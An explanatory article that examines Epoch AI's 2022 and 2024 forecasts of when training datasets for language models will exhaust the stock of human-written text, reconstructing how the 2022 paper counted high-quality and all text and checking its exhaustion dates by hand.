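# The 2022 split between high-quality and low-quality text in forecasts of language training data

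## The forecasts and the terms they use

Developers have trained each generation of large language models on more text than the last. In 2022 Epoch, a research group now called Epoch AI, tried to estimate when the growing datasets would catch up with the amount of text in existence. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) estimated two stocks of text. It forecast that high-quality text would run out before 2026, and that the stock it called low-quality, which actually included all text, would last until some time between 2030 and 2050. *Position* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), by the same six people, dropped this division. It estimated one stock of public text written by people and forecast that training datasets would reach its size between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median year.

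### Tokens, datasets and stocks

Both forecasts concern pretraining, the first stage in building a language model and the one that needs by far the most text. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next piece. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to give slightly more probability to the piece that actually follows. The loss measures the model's prediction error, so a lower loss means better prediction. Almost any writing can serve as training material, because the text already contains the correct next piece and nobody has to label it.

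The pieces are called tokens. A common English word is often a single token, while a rare one splits into several. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a token holds about 0.8 English words on average, so 9 trillion words are about 11 trillion tokens. The conversion is rough, because several entries in an Epoch AI table of models use 0.75 instead, and computer code breaks into shorter tokens than English prose. An error of that size hardly matters here, because the 2024 estimate of the stock is uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction.

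Dataset size is the number of distinct tokens a model trains on, each counted once. Our World in Data (2025) gives the example of someone who studies 100 bird photographs several times and has still learned from only 100. One run through the training data is a pass, technically called an "epoch" (not to be confused with the organisation Epoch AI). With many passes, a model can process far more text than its dataset contains. In an extreme case from the Epoch AI table, CodeT5+, a model for computer code, was trained for 10.8 passes over a dataset of 51.5 billion tokens, or about 556 billion tokens in total.

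The stock is an estimate of how much text exists that a developer could use, whether or not anyone has used it. The exhaustion date is the projected year in which the largest training dataset becomes as large as the stock. Training does not use text up, so a developer who has reached the limit can still train on all of it again, but can't make the next dataset larger by adding new text of the same kind. The date is not a forecast that progress will stop. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues estimated only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training by 2040, based on a poll of their own team.

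Exhaustion dates are early and close together because datasets grow much faster than the supply of text. Quach (2024), in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, cited Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, as saying that text on the internet was growing by about 7% a year and the data used for training by 200%, or tripling. At those rates, a stock of text ten times larger postpones the date by little more than two years. In the 2022 projections, datasets grew more slowly, which is part of the reason the two dates are so far apart.

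### Why developers want more text

A model improves with more text, but it also improves with more parameters, and both cost computation. The number of arithmetic operations in a training run is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes. A developer with a fixed budget C therefore has to choose between a large model that reads little and a smaller one that reads a lot.

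The standard answer comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained models of many sizes on varying amounts of text and looked for the combination with the lowest loss at each budget. One of their three methods fits the results to a formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never completely predictable. A/N^α is the added loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text. Adding parameters shrinks A/N^α but doesn't change B/D^β, so past some point a bigger model reduces the loss very little unless it is also trained on more text.

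Under all three methods, parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion, each with about the square root of computation. The fitted exponents for text were 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had estimated exponents of 0.27 for text and 0.73 for parameters. A hundredfold increase in computation calls for about three and a half times as much text under the older exponent and about ten times as much under the newer ones.

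People remember the result as a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Training at that ratio is compute-optimal, meaning it produces the best model for a fixed amount of computation. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their finding by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. DeepMind had already used the same amount of computation to train Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and about a quarter of the text. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%.

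The square root follows from the ratio in one step. If D is 20 times N, then C = 6 × D²/20, and so

D = √(20C/6)

Doubling the model to 140 billion parameters doubles the text to 2.8 trillion tokens and multiplies the computation by four. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* lists what the rule demands at other sizes:

| Parameters | Operations | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.21 × 10²⁰ | 20.2 billion |
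| 67 billion | 5.76 × 10²³ | 1.5 trillion |
| 175 billion | 3.85 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 trillion |
| 520 billion | 3.43 × 10²⁵ | 11.0 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 21.2 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 1.30 × 10²⁸ | 216.2 trillion |

A model with 520 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens, or about 9 trillion words, which is the size of the whole high-quality stock in the 2022 paper. Training it would take only about 60 times the computation DeepMind used to train Gopher. The stock of all text was about 80 times larger than the high-quality stock. Because computation rises with the square of the data, a compute-optimal run on all of it would take more than 6,000 times as much computation as the run on high-quality text. This difference largely explains how one paper could give one date a few years off and another a decade or more later.

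The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb. For a model with 175 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues give 3.7 trillion tokens in one place and 4.2 trillion in another, which is 21 or 24 per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the number as calibrated to real training runs rather than derived directly from the fitted formula. It has still held up reasonably well. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) reports that 20 was close to optimal on the Pile, a different collection of text from the one DeepMind used.

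*Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) varied how much text each token holds and found that the best number of parameters grows in proportion to the bytes of text, not the number of tokens. A developer who packs more text into each token should therefore use fewer than 20 tokens per parameter. The developer will still need about as much text as before, so changing how text is divided into tokens does not relieve a shortage of it.

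In the compute-optimal rule, D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats, whereas dataset size in the forecasts counts each token once. The two are equal only if the model makes a single pass over the data, so anyone who uses the rule to forecast demand for text also has to decide how much training on the same text a second or third time helps.

### Overtraining

Overtraining means training a model on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. Developers do this deliberately because the 20-token rule minimises only the cost of training. A company with many users also pays each time the model answers, and a smaller model costs less per answer, as *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) points out. The developer accepts a somewhat worse model than the same training budget could produce, and uses more text to train it.

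For example, Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, nearly eleven times the compute-optimal ratio. By the formulas above, the same computation could have trained a compute-optimal model of about 230 billion parameters on 4.6 trillion tokens. Elevenfold overtraining therefore took a little over three times the text, because text grows with the square root of the overtraining multiple when computation is fixed. This multiple is easily confused with the number of tokens per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* puts the smallest Llama 2 model at about 290 times the recommended ratio, but 290 is its number of tokens per parameter, and the multiple is about 14.

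Overtraining has become normal since the first forecast. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that the ratio of training data to parameters in openly downloadable models had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, and that recent models stood at 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) gives medians from a check of 257 models. Among dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for those with fewer than 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, had a median of 1,640 tokens per active parameter. Whether a mixture-of-experts model counts as overtrained can depend on whether the ratio uses active or total parameters.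 Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 484 tokens per active parameter but only 15.5 per total parameter, according to the Epoch AI table.

These ratios are less alarming for the supply of text than they look. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on the same number of tokens, 2 trillion, which works out to 286 tokens per parameter for the small model and 29 for the large one. The projected date when text runs out depends on the size of the largest dataset, so a tiny model with a huge ratio may have no effect on it.

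Overtraining brings the date forward when developers apply it to their largest models. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that public text is enough for a compute-optimal training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, a level it expected in 2028. Under the square-root formula, that run would use roughly 400 trillion tokens to train a model with 20 trillion parameters. Fivefold overtraining moves the projected date to 2027, and hundredfold overtraining moves it to 2025. The 2028 median therefore depends partly on a guess about how companies will divide their spending between training models and running them.

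### Where the question came from

The worry about text grew directly out of the Chinchilla result, which implied that developers competing to build models with more parameters had been training them on too little text. Scaling is the practice of improving models by making everything about them bigger. In 2022 a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, argued in the essay "chinchilla's wild implications" on the forum LessWrong that a shortage of good text would soon limit it.

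The essay made the argument without a dated forecast of supply and demand, which the 2022 paper set out to provide. Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways, by extending the past growth of datasets and by applying the compute-optimal rule to an estimate of future computation. They compared both projections with probabilistic estimates of how much text there would be. Their result assumed that trends in the use and production of data would continue and that nobody would find a much more efficient way to learn from the same text, and they acknowledged that these were "unrealistic assumptions".

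Epoch began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine-learning models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. It launched formally in April 2022 to study trends in the field and forecast when AI with very large effects on society would arrive. Its launch announcement introduced a founding team of seven, which included all six authors. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* lists a staff of 13 and a grant of $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder long interested in risks from AI. Epoch AI is now an independent nonprofit, and researchers and governments use its databases widely.

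The first forecast had spread so widely that it was still being repeated in 2024. That April, Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, said the largest models could run out of new text by the end of the year. Sevilla told Quach the same week that Epoch had already changed its mind and thought there would be enough public data "five or six years from now".

The preprint server arXiv lists the 2022 and 2024 papers as versions of a single entry, under one number that now opens the 2024 version. A citation by number therefore does not show which forecast the writer meant, and a reader who follows an old reference for "before 2026" finds a paper that gives 2028. The 2024 paper also appeared in the proceedings of ICML, a machine-learning conference, under a title that begins with the word "Position", so a citation to that version is unambiguous.

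## How the 2022 paper defined and counted high-quality text

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of high-quality text at 9 trillion words. They estimated the number of words in digital books, scientific papers and public computer code, then divided the total by the share of these three sources in the training datasets of the time. They did not count the rest of the stock, which is mostly web text.

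### A definition by source

The paper defines high-quality text by its source, regardless of how it reads. Villalobos and colleagues relied on the sources that language model developers had chosen for large training datasets, which were mainly books, news articles, scientific papers, Wikipedia and filtered web content. In their view, the text in all these sources "has passed usefulness or quality filters".

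For news, papers and open-source code, the filter is a professional standard such as peer review. Wikipedia text has to survive years of attention from committed editors. A web page passes if many readers react well to it, for example by upvoting a link to it on Reddit. The paper describes this as an imperfect working definition.

The definition fits web text worst, because developers were selecting much of their web text by software rather than by human judgements such as upvotes. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes how DeepMind built MassiveText, the dataset for Gopher, with a pipeline that removes poor, repetitive and duplicate documents. A footnote in the 2022 paper gives MassiveText's main web component as an example of filtered web content, and widens the test to any "proxy measure of quality". In practice, web text counted as high-quality if it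 had passed a developer's filter. In their summary, Villalobos and colleagues described high-quality text as "the kind of data commonly used to train large language models".

### Why the authors estimated two stocks

Developers were already treating some text as better than the rest. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, lightly filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, tended to be worse than curated collections. OpenAI therefore kept the pages that most resembled a set of reference texts, removed near-duplicates, and added books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens.

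Google filtered web text for its GLaM model in much the same way. Du, Huang and colleagues (*GLaM*, 2021) trained a classifier to tell Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites from other pages. They used its scores to pick 143 billion tokens of web text out of roughly 7 trillion, but included some low-scoring pages to limit the effect of the classifier's biases. A model trained on the filtered pages did better than one trained on the unfiltered ones. *Data Caricatures* (2025) describes a similar classifier for PaLM, Google's next large model, which used Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as examples of good text.

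The 2022 paper also stated that models trained on specialised text such as books and papers perform better, citing *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021). The Pile contains 825 gibibytes of mostly English text from 22 sources. Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on equal amounts, about 40 gigabytes, of either the Pile, raw English pages from Common Crawl, or CC-100, a version of Common Crawl filtered for likeness to Wikipedia. They tested the models on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage.

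| Training text | WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 5.59 | 50.1% |
| CC-100 | 8.27 | 49.7% |
| Raw Common Crawl | 11.75 | 43.8% |

This is good evidence against raw web text, but much weaker evidence that books and papers are better than well-filtered web pages. The Pile includes Wikipedia, which helps on WikiText, and the filtered web pages did about as well as the Pile on LAMBADA. More than a quarter of the Pile is itself web pages.

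The authors also did not know how much quality a developer should give up for more text, and wrote of their "limited insights and unawareness of research" on this trade-off. They therefore estimated a small stock, which is the limit if developers insist on the same kinds of text as before, and a large stock, which is the limit if they accept any text.

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) examined filters like GPT-3's and found that aggressive filtering made models worse at downstream tasks. That result suggests that the best cutoff lies somewhere between the high-quality and low-quality stocks. In their summary, Villalobos and colleagues named trade-offs between quantity and quality, and learned measures that could find good text in poor sources, as possible ways around a shortage, but they included neither in their model of the stock.

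### Whose writing passes the filter

A filter that selects text resembling Wikipedia and published books also favors the people who write that way. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description. They trained it to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages linked on Reddit from random pages in Common Crawl, and it was 91.7% accurate. Then they ran it on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools.

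Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. The average score was one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher. Together, the school and neighbourhood characteristics explained only about 14% of the variation between schools. Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those that used "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower.

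The scores also had little relation to other judgments of writing quality. The filter rated articles from unreliable news outlets as highly as those from reliable ones, and it ranked Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama below fan fiction. For essays from an English-language exam, the question the candidate had answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' mark did. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that any choice of reference texts carries a "language ideology", a set of usually unspoken beliefs about which language deserves respect. They said the same of the choices made by examiners and prize juries.

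The objection undermines the idea that the world contains a definite amount of high-quality text, because different reference texts would yield a different stock from the same web pages. It leaves open whether filtered text produces models with better test scores. How to define quality also remains an open question. *Data Caricatures* studied how common quality filters, two of them rebuilt from published descriptions, treat African American Language. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), a study of filtering web pages line by line, notes that no universal standard for high-quality data exists.

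### What the datasets contained

About half of the 2022 stock of "high-quality" text was selected web text rather than books and journals. Epoch AI's 2024 article *Will we run out of data?*, which shares the 2022 paper's title, describes the old estimate as a roughly even mix of scraped web pages and curated text.

Villalobos and colleagues got this mix from three datasets: the Pile, MassiveText and PaLM's training data. The table shows their summary next to the published proportions of the Pile and MassiveText. The last column is for GLaM, which they cited as an example of common practice but did not use in the calculation.

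| Source | 2022 summary | The Pile | MassiveText | GLaM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, forums and conversations | about 50% | 28% | 58% | 72% |
| Books | 15–20% | 15% | 27% | 20% |
| Scientific papers | 10–20% | 27% | no separate category | no separate category |
| Code | under 10% | 8% | 3% | no separate category |
| News | under 10% | no separate category | 10% | 2% |
| Wikipedia | small | 2% | 2% | 6% |

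The remaining fifth of the Pile consists of court opinions, patents, subtitles, questions and answers about programming, and other small collections. No dataset in the table matches the summary closely. Books, papers and code together make up about 50% of the Pile and 30% of MassiveText, and the authors used 30% to 50% as the range for their division. GLaM's share is 20%, which is below that range.

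These percentages are each source's share of the tokens used in training, and developers choose them. Rae and colleagues tuned theirs for the best performance on downstream tasks. News was the largest part of MassiveText, with 676 billion tokens, but they gave it only 10% of the training mix, while Wikipedia, with 4 billion tokens, got 2%. By token count, books and code made up 42% of MassiveText and web text only 29%, almost the reverse of the training mix. Du and colleagues likewise set GLaM's proportions according to how well each source worked in a small model. Web text wasn't scarce for OpenAI either, since it used less than half of its filtered Common Crawl pages to train GPT-3.

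### Counting code, papers and books

Villalobos and colleagues based their count of code on two archives. GitHub, the main host of public code, stored 21 terabytes of it in an Arctic vault in 2020. Software Heritage, which archives source code from many hosts, had 13 billion files, or 65 terabytes at 5 kilobytes per file. Stored projects include their past versions, so the researchers assumed that only about a quarter of the total was actual source code. At 200 billion words per terabyte, they estimated that there were 0.32 to 4.2 trillion words of code.

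These steps don't quite produce the published range. A quarter of 21 terabytes is 1.05 trillion words, and a quarter of 65 terabytes is 3.25 trillion. The published upper end, 4.2 trillion, equals the word count for 21 terabytes with no deduction for past versions.

A later count of code is much lower. The largest version of The Stack v2, a dataset that covers most public code, contains 775 billion tokens, according to a 2024 estimate of all the text in the world on the blog Educating Silicon. The 2022 paper's conversion gives about half a word per token of code, so this is roughly 0.39 trillion words, near the bottom of the published range.

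For scientific papers, the authors started from an estimate that the web held 114 million English-language articles in 2014. The Web of Science, a large index of research, had grown by about half since then, which suggested up to 170 million by 2022. Assuming 6,000 words per article, a length taken from the Pile, they estimated a total of 0.6 to 1 trillion words. Educating Silicon gets 0.8 trillion from 180 million papers of 4,500 words each. Both calculations start from the same 2014 estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

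Books needed two methods. One starts from the number of books published each year, for which the authors found figures between 500,000 and 4 million. If publishing has always grown by 4% a year, all the books ever published amount to

stock = yearly output / ln(1.04)

or about 25 times the current yearly output. At 2.6 million books a year, that would be 66 million. The authors assumed that between 2% and 20% of all books existed in digital form.

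The other method used the sizes of existing collections. Amazon's Kindle shop had 12 million e-books and the Internet Archive, a digital library, had 20 million, so the paper's guess for the total was 10 to 30 million books. At 100,000 words per book, that would be 1 to 3 trillion words. Averaging this with the first method's lower result gave 0.62 to 1.8 trillion words, or 6 to 18 million books.

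### From three sources to the whole stock

The last step is a division:

stock = (code + papers + books) / (their share of a dataset)

Readers can roughly check the result by hand using the midpoints below, which are in trillions of words. The midpoints are geometric (the square root of low times high) because the code range spans a factor of 13, and an ordinary average would lean heavily towards its upper end.

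| Source | Low | High | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.32 | 4.2 | 1.16 |
| Papers | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Books | 0.62 | 1.8 | 1.06 |
| Sum | 1.54 | 7.0 | 2.99 |

The geometric midpoint of 30% and 50% is about 39%, and 2.99 trillion words divided by 0.39 is 7.7 trillion. Ordinary averages give 4.27 trillion divided by 0.40, or 10.7 trillion. The published figure of 9 trillion lies between the two.

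The uncertainty range is 4.6 to 17 trillion words. Combining the most extreme inputs gives a wider range, from 3.1 trillion (1.54 divided by 0.5) to 23 trillion (7.0 divided by 0.3), but the inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. The confusion over code hardly affects the total. If the hand calculation uses 1.05 to 3.25 trillion words of code instead, it gives 9.5 trillion.

About half of the 9 trillion words, some 4.5 trillion, is web text that the authors did not count. They inferred the amount from the supply of books, papers and code and the proportion of training data that those sources make up. Finding another trillion words of excellent web pages in 2022 would not have changed the estimate. It would have risen only if there were more books, papers or code, or if developers used a smaller proportion of them. For the same 2.99 trillion words from those sources, MassiveText's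 proportion of 30% implies a total stock of 10 trillion words, while the Pile's 50% implies 6 trillion, even though the amount of text in the world is the same.

Villalobos and colleagues wrote that these sources would form part of a "hypothetical high-quality dataset", a fair description of what they measured. The stock is the size of the largest dataset a developer could build using the dataset recipes of 2021 and 2022. There is little support for treating it as a limit on all good text, because they included the source that developers could most easily have expanded only as a fixed proportion.

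Adding the three sources before dividing hides another problem. Code makes up less than 10% of the datasets but 39% of the counted words at the midpoint, and 60% at the upper end. Plentiful code therefore makes up for scarce papers. Taken separately, and in the Pile's proportions, the three sources would support datasets of very different sizes:

- Papers: 0.77 / 0.27 = 2.9 trillion words
- Books: 1.06 / 0.15 = 7 trillion words
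- Code: 1.16 / 0.076 = 15 trillion words

A developer who kept to the Pile's mix and used each text once would run out of papers before using a third of the published stock. A developer willing to replace papers with code could presumably also replace them with good web pages, in which case the web share would not be fixed.

### Later counts of books

The book figure combines a number of books with an average length. Harvard's library has since provided a large sample for checking the length. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) released 983,004 public-domain volumes that Google had scanned there, with a total of 242 billion tokens. The whole scanned collection averages 230,783 tokens per volume. At their rough conversion of 1.25 tokens per word, that is about 185,000 words, nearly twice the 100,000 that the 2022 paper assumed. The average includes some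 71,000 catalogue entries without any usable text, which lower it.

Harvard's collection is not typical of e-books, though. Most of the volumes with a usable date are from 1820 to 1920, and some of the bound material isn't books. Fewer than half of the tokens are English, and other languages often need more tokens per word, so 185,000 is probably too high. Collections closer to what developers used support the original assumption. The average book in MassiveText has 140,000 tokens, or about 112,000 words. In Books3, the Pile's main collection of modern books, the average is around 110,000 words, using the 2022 paper's conversion from bytes.

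The number of books is the weaker part of the estimate. Google reported in 2019 that it had scanned 40 million books, well above the 6 to 18 million that the paper's range implies. Educating Silicon puts Google's scans at 3.6 trillion words, assuming 90,000 words per book. The largest shadow libraries, which distribute books without permission, have 31 million books, or 2.8 trillion words, but it is unknown how many of these Google has also scanned. The roughly 180 million distinct titles ever published would come to 16 trillion words, but most would first need scanning.

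Whether Google's scans belong in the stock depends on who is training the model, because most developers other than Google don't have them. Harvard has released a small part of the scans for noncommercial use. That release contains about 0.19 trillion words, nearly a fifth of the midpoint for all books in the 2022 count.

Replacing the book midpoint with Google's 3.6 trillion words raises the hand-calculated stock from 7.7 trillion to 14 trillion words. Also using the lower count of public code reduces it to about 12 trillion. The published range includes both totals, so it was wide enough to cover these errors. A stock of 12 trillion words would have delayed exhaustion by less than a year, because the largest datasets were doubling in size about every 16 months.

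### Growth of 4–5% a year

Villalobos and colleagues also projected how the stock would grow. Scientists, professional writers and programmers produce much of the high-quality text, and the researchers reasoned that this output depends on how much an economy spends on such work. Countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, had spent about 2% of their GDP on research and development for two decades. If that share stays constant, the output of text should grow with the world economy, at around 4% a year. The number of scientific papers had been growing at a similar rate, about 4.5% a year.

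That reasoning covers only the half of the stock that professionals write. According to the paper, volunteers and ordinary internet users write the rest, including Wikipedia and the filtered web pages, and the paper's model of user-generated text should apply to that half. The growth rate in that model was about 7 or 8% a year in 2022, but the authors applied 4–5% to the whole high-quality stock. The choice matters little over a few years. After three years, 9 trillion words become 10.1 trillion at 4% and 11 trillion at 7%, while a dataset that doubles every 16 months becomes almost five times as large.

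## How the 2022 paper counted all text and projected the dates

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the high-quality stock from the contents of training datasets. No dataset came close to holding all text, so they estimated the larger stock by combining five rough models of how much people say, write and publish. The combined estimate has a median of 741 trillion words and a 90% interval from 69 trillion to 71,300 trillion, a factor of about a thousand.

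None of the models excludes high-quality text from this "low-quality" stock, but removing all 9 trillion high-quality words would lower the median by only about 1%. The caption of the table listing the models mislabels them as estimates of "high-quality language data". Villalobos and colleagues' summary of the paper describes the stock as English text, but a model that starts from the world's population, or from everyone online, includes text in every language.

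| Model | Median (trillion words) | 90% interval (trillion words) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech | 146,000 | 34,100–428,000 | 5.2% |
| Internet users | 2,010 | 647–6,280 | 8.1% |
| Popular platforms | 441 | 121–1,460 | 8.1% |
| Indexed websites | 221 | 52–6,530 | none given |
| Common Crawl | 96 | 45–284 | 16.7% |
| Combined | 741 | 69–71,300 | 7.2% |

### The five models

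The internet-users model multiplies three quantities:

words per year = population × share of people online × words per user

Villalobos and colleagues took population figures from United Nations projections and fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of people online, which rose from about zero in 1990 to 50% in 2018 and over 60% in 2022. They assumed that each user writes between 10,000 and 100,000 words a year and that this amount never changes. Someone who sends five ten-word text messages a day writes almost 20,000 words a year, while a professional writer can finish a 100,000-word book in six months. They then added up every year's output to get the stock.

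A simple calculation reproduces the published median. About 5 billion people were online in 2022. At about 32,000 words each, the geometric midpoint of the range, they would produce about 160 trillion words a year. If that is 8.1% of the stock, the stock is a little under 2,000 trillion words.

The authors expected growth in the total stock to slow from about 7% a year to 1% by 2100. In their model, yearly output levels off once nearly everyone is online, so each year's addition is a smaller percentage of a growing total. They tested this pattern on monthly submissions to Reddit, where an S-curve multiplied by exponential growth fitted better than either curve alone. The test supports the shape of the growth on only one site, and it doesn't measure how many words the average person writes. The tenfold range for that number accounts for nearly all of the model's uncertainty.

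The popular-platforms model starts with new text from YouTube, Twitter and blogs. The authors assumed that people upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, that 5% to 50% of it contains speech, and that an hour of speech holds 9,000 words. They added 500 million tweets a day of 10 to 50 words each, and 7.5 million blog posts a day of 100 to 1,000 words each. Twitter accounts for most of this text, at 2 to 20 trillion words a year. The upper figure looks like a mistake, since 500 million tweets a day of 50 words each make only about 9 trillion words a year. The authors then guessed that the three sources produce between 5% and 40% of everything on the internet, which gave a total of 8.9 to 110 trillion words a year. The median stock corresponds to about 7,000 words a year per internet user, less than the minimum in the internet-users model.

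To estimate the stock of recorded speech, the authors assumed that each person says or writes 5,000 to 20,000 words a day and that between 0.5% and 50% of those words pass through a digital device. Phone calls and video meetings count even if nobody saves them. The median stock and its growth rate together imply about 2,600 such words a day for every person alive. Much of this stock therefore consists of words that somebody could have recorded but probably didn't. The stock is about 70 times larger than the next largest estimate.

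The indexed-websites model is closer to what a developer can download. Search engines list tens of billions of pages, a number that had stayed roughly constant, and the authors assumed 500 to 50,000 words per page. The appendix gives the resulting total as 10 to 1,000 trillion words, but the main table has 52 to 6,530 trillion, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. An average of 50,000 words, half the length of a book, is also hard to believe. According to a footnote on the length of blog posts, a typical Common Crawl document has roughly 100 to 1,000 words. At 1,000 words per page, 50 billion pages hold 50 trillion words, about the bottom of the table's range. The authors still used this approach for their 2024 estimate.

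Only the fifth model measures text that somebody has already collected. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contained 5 to 10 terabytes of compressed text, and half of the web addresses in it were new. The authors assumed that half of the text was new too, and estimated that Common Crawl added 8 to 44 trillion words a year. This probably overstates the amount of distinct text, because a copy of an old article at a new address counts as new.

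### Who could use so much text

Villalobos and colleagues matched points in the thousandfold range to who could obtain that much text. A single rich company such as Google very likely has access to about 100 trillion words, and all technology companies together have about 1,000 trillion. Humanity might collect 10,000 trillion in a worldwide effort lasting years, by recording every text message, phone call and video meeting. The researchers described such practices as "very far outside the Overton window", meaning far beyond what the public would currently accept.

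On this reading, the median of 741 trillion words is more than seven times what one company could get. The authors wrote that the high end comes from "two highly theoretical models that we trust the least". These are presumably the models based on recorded speech and internet users, which have the highest medians. The medians of the other three models have a geometric mean of about 210 trillion words, less than a third of the published figure.

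The difference has less effect on the date because datasets grow so quickly. At the paper's rate of one doubling every 15.8 months, a company limited to 100 trillion words would run out almost four years before the date for the median stock.

### Two projections of demand

The first projection assumes that language datasets keep growing at their past rate. Epoch AI had found, from a collection of more than 200 training datasets, that language datasets doubled in size every 15.8 months (with an uncertainty range of 11.2 to 20.9 months), or grew by 69% a year. The largest contained about 2 trillion words. Epoch AI has since estimated faster growth, by a factor of 3.7 a year.

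Villalobos and colleagues thought that extending the trend was likely to mislead, because datasets had grown during an abnormally large increase in computation. They therefore based their second projection on the computation that developers will be able to use, and calculated how much text would be compute-optimal for it.

The paper cited a 2022 projection by Epoch AI for future computation. The computation used in the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since the rise of deep learning, compared with about every 20 months before. Growth that fast can't continue for long, because spending would outgrow the economy. Epoch AI considered three scenarios in which the fast growth lasted another 8, 12 or 18 years, and weighted them 75%, 20% and 5%. It then simulated 10,000 paths that gradually return to the slower rate.

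Under the compute-optimal rule, text grows with the square root of computation, so it doubles half as often. While computation doubles every six months, demand for text doubles every 12 months, faster than the historical trend. Once computation doubles only every 20 months, demand for text doubles every 40 months. The computation-based projection therefore reaches a small stock slightly sooner than the historical projection does, but a large stock much later.

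This projection assumes that developers follow the compute-optimal rule, but they may not. Google trained PaLM in 2022 with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, according to Epoch AI's list of models. Under the rule, the dataset for that much compute would have about 2.3 trillion words, but PaLM's had 0.58 trillion.

### The crossing points

Villalobos and colleagues gave the exhaustion dates as decimal years, so 2024.5 means the middle of 2024. The brackets contain 90% intervals.

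| Stock | Past growth of datasets | Available computation |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.55–2025.75) | 2024.1 (2023.2–2025.3) |
| All text | 2032.4 (2028.4–2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6–2048.9) |

A hand calculation of the first date uses only the number of doublings between the largest dataset and the stock:

log₂(9 trillion / 2 trillion) = 2.2 doublings

At 15.8 months each, these doublings take just under three years. The paper gives 2 trillion words as the largest dataset size "as of October 2022", so datasets would match the stock in size in the second half of 2025, or near the end of that year if the stock grows by 4–5% annually. That is more than a year later than the published median. For the larger stock, growing from 2 trillion to 741 trillion words takes 8.5 doublings, or 11.2 years. Datasets would then match it at the start of 2034, or in about 2035 if the stock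 grows. The published median is again earlier, at 2032.4.

The paper does not explain these differences, and its appendix refers readers to the code for the full models. The starting date could account for most of the gap. "As of October 2022" may mean only that an earlier record still stood. Epoch AI's list gives 1.9 trillion data points for M6-T, a text and image model that Alibaba published in March 2021. If the 2 trillion words date from March 2021, the same doublings end in early 2024 and mid-2032, both within half a year of the published medians. Growth in the stocks would add a month or two to the first date and about a year to the second.

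The published intervals are also narrower than one would expect from the inputs. The high and low estimates of all text are ten doublings apart, which is 13 years of growth at the historical rate, even before adding uncertainty about that rate, but the interval in the table is less than 11 years wide.

Readers can check the computation-based dates the same way, by putting Epoch AI's median forecasts into D = √(20C/6) and converting tokens to words.

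| Year | Projected operations | Compute-optimal dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7.9 × 10²⁵ | 13 trillion words |
| 2030 | 4.7 × 10²⁸ | 320 trillion words |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10³² | 24,000 trillion words |

Demand passes the high-quality stock about half a year before the 2025 figure, reasonably close to the published 2024.1. For all text, the calculation gives around 2033, more than seven years before the published 2040.5. By 2040, the compute-optimal dataset would be about ten times the entire stock, even if the stock had kept growing by 7% a year.

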